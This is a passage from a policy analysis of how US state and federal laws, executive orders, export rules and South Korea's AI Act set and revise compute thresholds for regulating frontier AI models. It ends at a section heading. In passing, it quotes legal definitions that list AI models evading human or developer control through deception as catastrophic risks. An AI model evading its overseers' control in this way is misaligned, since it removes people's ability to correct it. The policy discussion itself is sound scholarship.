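New York and Illinois have also chosen annual advice followed by a decision of the legislature, with reviews beginning in 2028 and 2029. New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, had no such review, as the California committee pointed out at the time, but the 2026 amendments added one. New York goes further than California by also giving an agency power to make rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, and according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, it may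 do so as needed to implement the Act. The office probably cannot change the 10^26 threshold, because the statute sets that number, but it could clarify how developers should count their compute. Such rules could decide borderline cases, much as the European Commission's guidelines do.

The staggered reviews could make each state reluctant to act alone. The three laws now use almost the same definition, which makes them easier for developers to follow. If California lowered its threshold in 2028, companies would face different rules in different states until New York and Illinois did the same, and California would have to defend that extra burden.

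### Advice compared with agency power

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as "designed to evolve" and predicts that the reviews will prevent scope creep as more models cross the threshold. The Assembly committee wanted the reviews for nearly the opposite reason: efficiency might let dangerous models be trained with less compute. An adviser can present both problems and leave elected members to decide whether the law should follow the frontier or a fixed level of danger. This is an advantage of the advisory approach because that decision is more political than technical.

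Advice can also be broader than a narrow delegated power. The Department of Technology can recommend dropping compute as a criterion, while SB 1047's agency could only have changed the compute threshold, not the cost floor.

The weakness of advice is that the old definition stays if nobody acts. SB 1047 would have required new regulations every year, so the agency would have had to justify leaving the threshold alone or break the law. Under SB 53, the definition can stay wrong for years even if the department does its job perfectly.

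An agency with the power to act may not use it either. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation but had not done so by December 2026. The Attorney General's power in the July draft was also optional, so it might have gone unused too. The best Californian design would have combined the annual duty in SB 1047 with two features of the July draft, the freedom to change the measure and the limit on who could be covered. That would have kept the main political choice with the legislature and made someone responsible for the details.

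How much this matters depends on what the definition triggers. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information and report incidents, so a badly placed threshold means that the state misses some information and a few companies do extra paperwork. But in November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. If the legislature attaches such standards to the present definitions, a powerful model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would be exempt from them too, and waiting a year or more for a new statute would be much harder to defend.

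## Definitions set by US executive order and Commerce rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department could replace it. The department had not done so when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California, New York and Illinois later put the same figure into statutes, but did not include the order's provision for updating it.

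### A description, interim numbers and a duty to update

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control through deception. A model with added safeguards still meets the definition.

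A company could not reliably tell from this description whether a planned model would qualify, so Section 4.2(b) set figures that applied until Commerce wrote its own conditions.

| What a company had to report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations |
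| Computing clusters | Peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with networking above 100 gigabits per second |

The biology threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a specialised model can become dangerous with much less training. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, used about 10^24 operations, so it was above the biology threshold but far below the general one.

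The cluster threshold is a computing speed rather than a total number of operations. It corresponds to about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of its peak speed, such a cluster would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

The Secretary of Commerce had to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting defence, energy, diplomatic and intelligence officials. This power was broader than the European Commission's over its threshold. Commerce could raise or lower the numbers, and the term "technical conditions" was probably broad enough to let it replace compute with another measure, such as benchmark scores. The description of a dual-use model would have guided those choices.

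However, the order set no deadline for the first definition. Until Commerce issued it, the order covered every model above the interim figures, whether or not the model matched the description.

The order gave Commerce a separate power to define which models could help with cyberattacks, so that US cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained such models. The interim threshold was again 10^26 operations, combined with the cluster test. Commerce could have lowered this threshold without changing the other if it found that models needed less training compute to help with cyberattacks than to pose other dangers.

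### The 2024 reporting rule

Commerce could collect information without first writing a rule because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information about industries that support national defence. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models.

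A rule for regular reporting took longer. Commerce released a draft on 9 September 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The draft, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days.

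A company that no longer met the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven quarterly reports with nothing new. So if Commerce had raised a threshold, companies that fell below the new one would still have had to file short reports for almost two years.

In the preamble, Commerce said it had included the order's technical conditions and would update them as appropriate. But the proposed rule left out the order's lower threshold for biology and raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second, while keeping the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. Commerce's first use of its power would have narrowed the order's coverage, so a model like ESM3 would no longer have qualified.

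Comments closed on 11 October 2024. Trump revoked the order three months later through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and Commerce never issued a final rule. The revocation removed Commerce's instructions but not the legal authority that an earlier executive order had delegated to it under the Defense Production Act, so the new administration could still have finished the rule.

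Commerce had little reason to change the 10^26 threshold while the order was in force, because the first model known to have crossed it, Grok-3, came out a month after the order was revoked. That period therefore provides little evidence about whether Commerce would have kept the threshold current.

### A threshold tied to open-weight models

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued an export rule with a threshold that could change automatically. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mainly concerned chips but also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the rule did not control open-weight models, whose developers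 publish the weights for anyone to download.

The rule applied to closed models above 10^26 operations, but exempted any that were less powerful than the strongest open-weight model. If training compute is the measure of power, this amounts to a formula:

threshold = max(10^26, C_open)

C_open is the compute used to train the largest open-weight model. In January 2025, the largest whose training compute was known was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold was at its minimum of 10^26. If a developer had then published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have risen to that level. Export controls would have automatically stopped applying to a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

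The reasoning is that an export control achieves little if foreign buyers can download a better model. This is a stronger reason to release a model from control than the one behind Kumar and Manning's moving threshold, though the model is still no safer. The formula suits export controls, which are meant to deny a capability to foreign rivals, but it would suit safety testing or incident reporting less well.

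The formula can only raise the threshold, because nobody can recall weights already downloaded. It therefore cannot lower the threshold to cover efficient closed models trained with less than 10^26 operations.

Whether a closed model needs a licence also depends on what counts as the strongest open-weight model. Suppose an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations outperforms a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. If officials compared compute, the closed model would still need a licence, although foreign buyers could already download a better model. If they compared capabilities, they could exempt the closed model, but companies would have to know how officials ranked models to tell whether they needed a licence.

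A company in any country could also have raised the threshold for its competitors by publishing the weights of one very large model. Every weaker closed model in the United States would then have been exempt from the controls.

The rule was never tested in practice. It took effect on 13 January 2025, according to Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), but companies did not have to comply with its main requirements until 15 May. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that Commerce told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement.

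### A classified threshold

Trump's order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026), contains no compute threshold. It directs agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" by 1 August 2026 to test models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

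This approach avoids several problems with compute thresholds. If a distilled model is good enough at breaking into computer systems, the NSA can cover it even if its developer used little compute. The NSA can also change the threshold without proposing a rule or taking public comments.

The test is also narrower because it covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not qualify, whereas Biden's order listed both dangers.

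A developer that doesn't know the threshold cannot tell on its own whether a model is covered. The order provides for a voluntary framework through which developers can ask the government. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could lawfully have imposed licensing only under an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress.

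### What officials issued in August 2026

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported a White House official's statement on 3 August that the framework had been finished by the deadline. The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not require the framework to be secret, but the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

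Staff from leading AI companies reviewed the framework at the White House the next day. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites sources briefed on the meetings, who said a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, heard the same from a person familiar with the briefing. It is unclear how these criteria relate to the NSA's classified threshold.

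The exemption for open models makes less sense in this framework than it did in the export rule. Controls on weights that are already public would be futile, but a review before release could find dangerous capabilities while the developer can still withhold the weights. Officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). They wrote the current definition in private and could change it in private to include these models.

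More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework's release in September, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. That month the advocacy group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records after suing the government, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost everything of substance was blacked out. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

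### Controls on named models

The government has also restricted models without using a threshold. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this made the framework voluntary in name only. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it broadly.

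The Center is a left-leaning critic of the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also described the system as "de facto licensing", according to Nolan. OpenAI's decision is consistent with that view, though the company may have had other reasons to cooperate.

Naming specific models is the fastest way to control them, and it always covers the intended ones, which a compute threshold may not. But other companies cannot know what would put their own models on the list. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June decision entirely arbitrary because officials had no formal testing process or agreed thresholds. With a published definition, courts and companies could have checked the decision against it.

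### Speed, short life and secrecy

Executive action is usually much faster than ordinary rulemaking. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives average rulemaking times of 18 months at the Department of Transportation and three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. The table compares the federal AI measures.

| Measure | Time needed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
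| Executive Order 14110 | Reporting began within 88 days | Revoked after less than 15 months |
| 2024 reporting rule | More than 10 months from the order to a draft | Never took effect |
| 2025 export rule | Legally effective on the day of its announcement | Abandoned after four months, before enforcement |
| Executive Order 14409 | 60 days allowed for the threshold and framework | Framework still unpublished in October 2026 |

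Commerce could issue the export rule so quickly because export control law exempts it from the usual duty to take comments first. The drawback is that measures made this quickly can also be easy to reverse. A new president can revoke an executive order immediately. Repealing a final rule normally requires another rule, but in 2025 Commerce announced, without issuing one, that it would not enforce the export rule.

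A short-lived rule also leaves officials with less evidence for writing the next one. If quarterly reporting had begun in 2025, Commerce would now have almost two years of confidential figures on the largest training runs instead of outside estimates.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and hostile governments could learn which attacks worry American officials most. But the NSA could keep the test questions secret and still publish the kinds of capability it measures and the rules for changing the threshold, much as schools do with exams.

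The secrecy also makes it harder for states to follow the federal government. California's Department of Technology cannot compare a threshold of 10^26 operations with a classified score in its annual review. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, "where it can be seen and questioned".

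## The FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds but not lower them

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let a Commerce Department official raise the federal threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation, but lowering it would take a new act of Congress. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk reporting duties on AI developers, so California and New York could no longer cover models that fall below the federal threshold.

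### From annual advice to a one-way power

The bill's main sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a much longer text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, largely copied California's approach to updating. The head of a Commerce Department centre for AI standards would have recommended changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2028 and every year after. These changes could have widened or narrowed the definitions. In the same report, the head would have informed Congress of gaps in the centre's legal powers.

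The draft's transparency rules would also have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the same limit on the override of state laws. If the draft had become law in December 2026, Congress would have received recommendations in January 2028 and January 2029, then faced a renewal vote by December 2029, at which it could easily have corrected the threshold.

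On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a separate bill, H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes it as part of the same broader framework. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives contains neither the recommendations nor the expiry date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would still report to Congress every year from 2028, but only about safety incidents. Instead of giving advice on the thresholds, the Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them.

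In September, LegiScan still listed no action on H.R. 9925 since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that even those 11 bills had not reached the House floor by mid-September. If Congress does not pass H.R. 9925 before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A new bill would give the sponsors a chance to revise the updating power, which they have already rewritten once in seven weeks.

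### What section 3(f) allows

Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold and the revenue and spending thresholds that place developers in higher tiers. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the decision with reasons. Nothing requires the Under Secretary to consider publicly whether a threshold is too high. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office also describes a power to increase the thresholds.

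A new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule was published. This delay is odd because the power can only relieve companies of duties, and rules that lift a restriction are exempt even from the usual 30-day wait. Six months to prepare would make sense if the threshold could be lowered, but the bill does not allow that.

The section also contains drafting errors. It refers to "subsection (l)" of the definitions, which have numbered paragraphs and no lettered subsections. Since "l" is the twelfth letter, a court would probably read this as the twelfth paragraph, which defines a frontier model. Another error could matter more. The Under Secretary must consider how a change would affect companies subject to "sections 5 and 6", but the basic reporting duties are in section 4. Read literally, this leaves out the smaller developers that have only the section 4 duties.

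### Criteria that can call for a lower threshold

The bill directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best covers only the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as the model helping to develop a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

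This is a fixed level of danger, whereas California targets models at the frontier. To keep matching that level, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. The bill lists algorithmic efficiency first among the factors the Under Secretary must consider.

Suppose tests in 2029 show that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can help non-experts make a biological weapon. Under the criteria, the threshold should then be below 3 × 10^25, but the Under Secretary has no power to lower it. A court would almost certainly treat the criteria as limits on the power to raise the threshold, because the section grants no other power. The threshold would stay at 10^26, and the Under Secretary would not have violated any duty.

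The criteria could still prevent a bad increase. An Under Secretary who wanted a threshold of 10^27 would have to explain why models between 10^26 and 10^27 did not present catastrophic risk. That would be hard now, given how little compute Anthropic says most of its frontier models needed. An Under Secretary who applied the criteria faithfully might never find an increase justified, in which case the threshold would stay the same until Congress changed it.

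A one-way power suits the dollar thresholds better. With inflation of 3% a year, a $5 billion threshold loses about a quarter of its real value in ten years, and only an increase can correct that. But the criteria also include the changing cost of developing models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and each dollar buys 50% more compute, the cost of training a model with that capability falls 4.5-fold a year. This effect is far larger than that of inflation, and it is a reason to lower the dollar thresholds.

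### Whether the Under Secretary could reverse an increase

Suppose the Under Secretary raises the compute threshold to 10^27 operations in 2030, and a year later a model trained with 4 × 10^26 turns out to be dangerous. The bill does not make clear whether the Under Secretary could restore the old threshold.

If a rule raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27, then on a strict reading only Congress could lower it again. But the power is to increase the threshold "specified in" the definition, which would still be 10^26, so any number above that could count as an increase, even if it were lower than the previous rule's. Federal law also defines rulemaking to include repealing a rule, and a repeal would restore the figure in the statute.

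The second reading is more convincing, because it is hard to see why Congress would want to make an agency's mistake permanent. But a company freed by the increase would have good reason to sue if the increase were reversed. The sponsors could settle the question by adding one sentence that allows the Under Secretary to lower a threshold as far as the original figure.

### How long a change would take

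Suppose a new Congress passes the same text and the president signs it on 1 July 2027. The Under Secretary uses the full two years before the first review, takes another year to write a rule, and then waits the required 180 days. The last column assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is near the low end of the estimates.

| Date | Step | Compute that matches a 10^26 model from July 2027 |
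|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | The bill becomes law | 10^26 |
| 1 July 2029 | The Under Secretary finishes the first review | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 1 July 2030 | Commerce publishes the final rule | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 28 December 2030 | The new threshold takes effect | 2.1 × 10^24 |

After three and a half years, threefold annual gains compound to 3^3.5, or about 47. The threshold would then be about 47 times too high for the capability it marked in 2027, and the new rule could only widen the gap. If the Under Secretary had raised the threshold to 3 × 10^26, it would be about 140 times too high.

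The Under Secretary could act sooner, since two years is the maximum time between reviews. If the Under Secretary started on the first day and took a year to write the rule, the total would fall to 18 months and the efficiency gain to about fivefold. But rules often take more than a year, and the office would probably leave an optional rule on thresholds until last. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, outside assessors and modified models. The bill provides no funding for the office, whereas the June draft authorised $100 million a year for the existing centre.

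The timetable would therefore be slow even if the sponsors changed "increase" to "adjust". Companies that deserved relief would have to keep filing reports through the review, the rulemaking and the 180 days, even if everyone agreed from the start that the threshold was too low.

### Tiers based on revenue and spending

Section 3(f) would matter less if the heaviest duties did not depend on compute. The bill tries to separate those duties from compute by dividing developers into three tiers. It counts a developer's revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years, including those of affiliated companies.

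| Tier | Compute | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, commission a yearly audit and register |
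| Very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

In the June draft, a company needed more than $50 million in annual revenue to count as a frontier developer. A start-up with billions from investors and no sales could have trained the world's largest model without having any duties under the draft. Under H.R. 9925, that start-up would have the duties of the lowest tier, but it still could not enter the higher tiers until it had earned $50 million over three years.

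The spending test is also fairly hard to evade through accounting, because the bill counts AI development costs that a company has paid or incurred, whether it records them as a current expense or spreads them over many years.

However, every tier includes the compute test. Four imaginary companies show the effect.

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Tier |
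|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | None | $4 billion | Frontier |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | $4 billion | Large |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Very large |
| D | 9 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $15 billion | None |

Company D is as rich as company C and may have better models, but it has no duties. If it trained one model above the 10^26 threshold, it would become a very large frontier developer, but it would have to publish reports only on models above that threshold. The tiers work well for identifying which companies can bear heavier duties, but compute still determines which models those duties cover.

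*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposed a bigger change. The law would identify companies rather than models, for example by their annual spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks come from how a company works as a whole, including how well it guards its models and how it uses them internally. A company test would cover company D no matter how efficient its training became, and nobody would have to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress.

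A company test would have its own errors. A car maker that spent $2 billion on self-driving software could qualify without training a general-purpose model, unless the law added a test of what the company builds. A small company that used distillation to make a dangerous model for $20 million would not be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this gap partly to protect small firms, but it is a more serious problem for a law aimed at catastrophic risk than for one aimed at the leading companies.

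The bill could combine the two approaches by applying the compute test only to companies below the top spending tier. A compute threshold set too high would then mainly exempt smaller developers, and the biggest spenders could not avoid the law by training more efficiently.

### What a higher threshold would remove

Raising the threshold would end reporting duties for models that fall below it and also exempt them from emergency orders. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals. This power covers only frontier models, so if the threshold were 10^27 operations, the Secretary could not use it on a model trained with 5 × 10^26.

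The developer of that model would lose some protection too. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and it gives developers a hearing, time limits and court review. For models below the threshold, officials could still use their other powers, such as the export controls that Commerce applied to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

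This part of the bill does address distillation. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order restricting a model also covers later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The definition of a frontier model has no similar provision, so a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would come under federal control only if the government had already restricted the model it was distilled from.

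### State laws and the federal threshold

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Unlike the federal duties, this ban has no compute threshold. It protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model.

A developer would therefore have no federal duties for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and states could not impose comparable duties. Each increase in the federal threshold would put more models in this position. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set conditions for the systems they buy. California could, for example, refuse to buy a model unless its developer had published a safety framework, but this would have little effect on a developer that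 did not sell to the state.

The word "new" might exempt existing state duties, but the Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. Even if those laws survived, a state that later lowered its threshold would impose new obligations on the developers the lower threshold added. California's Department of Technology could still recommend a lower threshold each year, but the legislature could no longer adopt it for these duties.

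The ban on state laws would make a mistake in the federal threshold more serious, because only Congress could lower the threshold anywhere in the country. Without the ban, any of the three states could cover the models that the federal threshold missed. The June draft would have limited a similar restriction on the states to three years, but H.R. 9925 has no time limit. American companies that sell models in Europe would still have duties there above 10^25 operations, but they would report to the European Commission.

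### The dispute over a one-way power

Supporters of a one-way power can argue that elected legislators should decide who is subject to the law. A developer that breaks the reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. If the Under Secretary could lower the threshold, an unelected official could expose companies that Congress never considered to those penalties.

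The one-way power also makes the law more predictable for companies behind the frontier. A start-up that plans a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations can raise money knowing that only Congress could bring that model under the law. Obernolte said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill as a whole would give developers "clear rules of the road".

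Removing duties may also require a faster process than adding them. If dozens of models cross 10^26 operations, as Kumar and Manning forecast, and most prove harmless, an agency could exempt them by raising the threshold, without waiting for Congress to take up a minor technical bill.

The argument about elected legislators is the best of these, but it is a better reason to limit a power to lower the threshold than to withhold that power. Congress could set a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27, and let the Under Secretary move the threshold within it. Legislators would then have approved every threshold the Under Secretary could choose. A start-up could plan around the bottom of the range, and the 180-day delay would give it time to prepare for a change.

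The tiers also weaken the case for a power that can only raise thresholds. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with large revenues and spending, so a lower compute threshold would require small developers only to publish a report with each new frontier model and to report serious incidents. The companies that took on heavy duties would be rich ones with efficient models, which a law on catastrophic risk most needs to cover.

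A one-way power would also distort lobbying. Companies that wanted a higher threshold could ask a single official, but people who wanted a lower one would have to persuade both houses of Congress and the president. Over ten years, that difference could move the threshold upwards even if the evidence for raising and lowering it were equally strong.

Senator Jerry Moran's incident-reporting bill, by contrast, leaves thresholds entirely to regulation, so an agency could raise or lower them as evidence came in. But companies would not know whether the law covered them until the agency had written its first rule, and Commerce can take a long time, as it did under Biden's executive order. Congress could avoid this problem by putting a figure in the statute that applies until the agency replaces it.

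### What the courts would allow

Recent changes in US administrative law do not require Congress to limit the power to raising thresholds. Even after *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, and a court then checks that the agency has stayed within its power and explained its decision. Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary would largely decide between 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26, but a court would decide for itself whether the Under Secretary could repeal an increase.

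An agency has less room to interpret an exact number than a verbal definition. It could not, for example, interpret a threshold of 10^26 to include 9 × 10^25. By contrast, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that applied a 1968 definition of "firearm" to some kits for building guns at home. The statute covered weapons that a person could readily convert to fire, and the Court found that some kits met that definition.

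The Under Secretary might instead try to count more of the compute used to develop a model, such as the operations used to train a teacher model for distillation. The European Commission has used counting rules to change which models its own threshold covers. H.R. 9925 gives the Under Secretary no express power to write such rules, and after *Loper Bright* a court would decide for itself what the definition includes. If Congress wants flexible counting rules, it should authorise them in the bill's text.

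The nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over, is also unlikely to prevent Congress from letting a regulator move a compute threshold in either direction. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld by 6 to 3 the communications regulator's power to set the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. The majority rejected the challengers' argument that Congress had to cap the amount, because the statute gave the regulator enough guidance. A power to adjust a compute threshold, guided by a definition of catastrophic risk, would be much narrower than the power the Court upheld.

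The major questions doctrine is a greater threat to vague powers. Courts applying it expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of vast economic or political significance. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let the president impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on this doctrine. An agency that used a general rulemaking power to bring hundreds of AI companies under a law could face the same objection. A clause expressly allowing the Under Secretary to lower the threshold to 10^25 would largely answer it.

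The notice and comment process that H.R. 9925 requires would still slow any change. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the agency had probably failed to answer an important concern raised in the comments. The Under Secretary would have to carefully answer objections about efficiency, distillation and unreliable compute estimates, whether the change raised or lowered the threshold.

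Lawsuits are much more likely over a decrease in the threshold than over an increase. A company newly covered by a lower threshold could sue immediately, and under *Corner Post* (2024) a company founded years later could usually sue within six years of the rule first affecting it. Few people could challenge an increase. The companies it exempted would have no reason to, and in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) the Supreme Court held that advocacy groups cannot sue simply because they spend money opposing an agency's decision. A competitor still above the new threshold might have a case, but it would probably prefer to ask for a further increase.

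## Thresholds left to decrees and secondary rules in Asian AI laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on AI systems above a threshold of training compute, which the government sets by presidential decree. The government can change the threshold in about two months without a vote in parliament. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations in January 2026 and did not change it when it amended the decree that July. Vietnam's AI law gives the prime minister a similar power over a list of high-risk systems. Japan and China regulate AI without a compute threshold.

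### Four layers of Korean rules

Article 32 of the Korean Act covers AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a standard set by presidential decree. According to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea’s Framework Act on the Development of AI*, companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and be ready to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must also report the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

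Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a hierarchy of rules in which each layer adds detail to the one above.

| Layer | Who can change it | What it settles for the largest systems |
|---|---|---|
| Act | National Assembly | The duties, and the use of training compute as the test |
| Presidential decree | Cabinet and president | The amount of compute |
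| Notices | Minister of Science and ICT | How to count compute and how to comply |
| Guidelines (not binding) | Ministry of Science and ICT | Methods, checklists and examples |

The government can change the compute threshold by decree, but only the National Assembly could replace compute with another measure, because the Act itself refers to cumulative compute. CCIA (2025), the technology lobby group, urged the ministry to drop compute from the decree and judge systems by their capabilities. It pointed out that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, would be exempt from the duties because of its low training compute, despite having capabilities comparable to those of covered models. In *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, a Washington think tank, also calls the Act's compute thresholds blunt and prefers performance-based oversight.

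CCIA also asked the ministry to apply the threshold to models instead of systems. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and three others build a chatbot, a translation service and a coding tool on it. If the model's compute counts towards every system that contains it, all three products exceed the threshold and their owners may have to assess the same risks separately. American and European rules avoid this because they cover models. The Korean Act uses the word "system", so the ministry could at most soften the effect through its rules for counting compute.

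The Act gives the government a narrower power over "high-impact AI", meaning systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, loans and medical devices. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas and includes a clause that lets a presidential decree add others but not remove any. The draft decree of September 2025 still covered only ten sectors.

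### How the government makes a decree

The responsible ministry writes a draft, consults other ministries and publishes it for comment, normally for at least 40 days. Officials then review the regulatory burden, and the Ministry of Government Legislation checks the legal basis and the wording. Vice-ministers discuss the text before the cabinet approves it and the president signs it.

The ministry must send the decree to the National Assembly, where a committee can report that the text departs from the Act, but the government decides how to respond. The Assembly cannot veto the decree, whereas in the EU either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act.

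Work on the first decree began on 15 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). The ministry released a draft on 8 September and took formal comments from 12 November to 22 December. President Lee Jae-myung signed the decree on 21 January 2026, and it took effect the next day together with the Act. Korean law normally requires a decree that imposes duties to be published at least 30 days before it takes effect, but allows exceptions for urgent reasons.

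### The number and two added conditions

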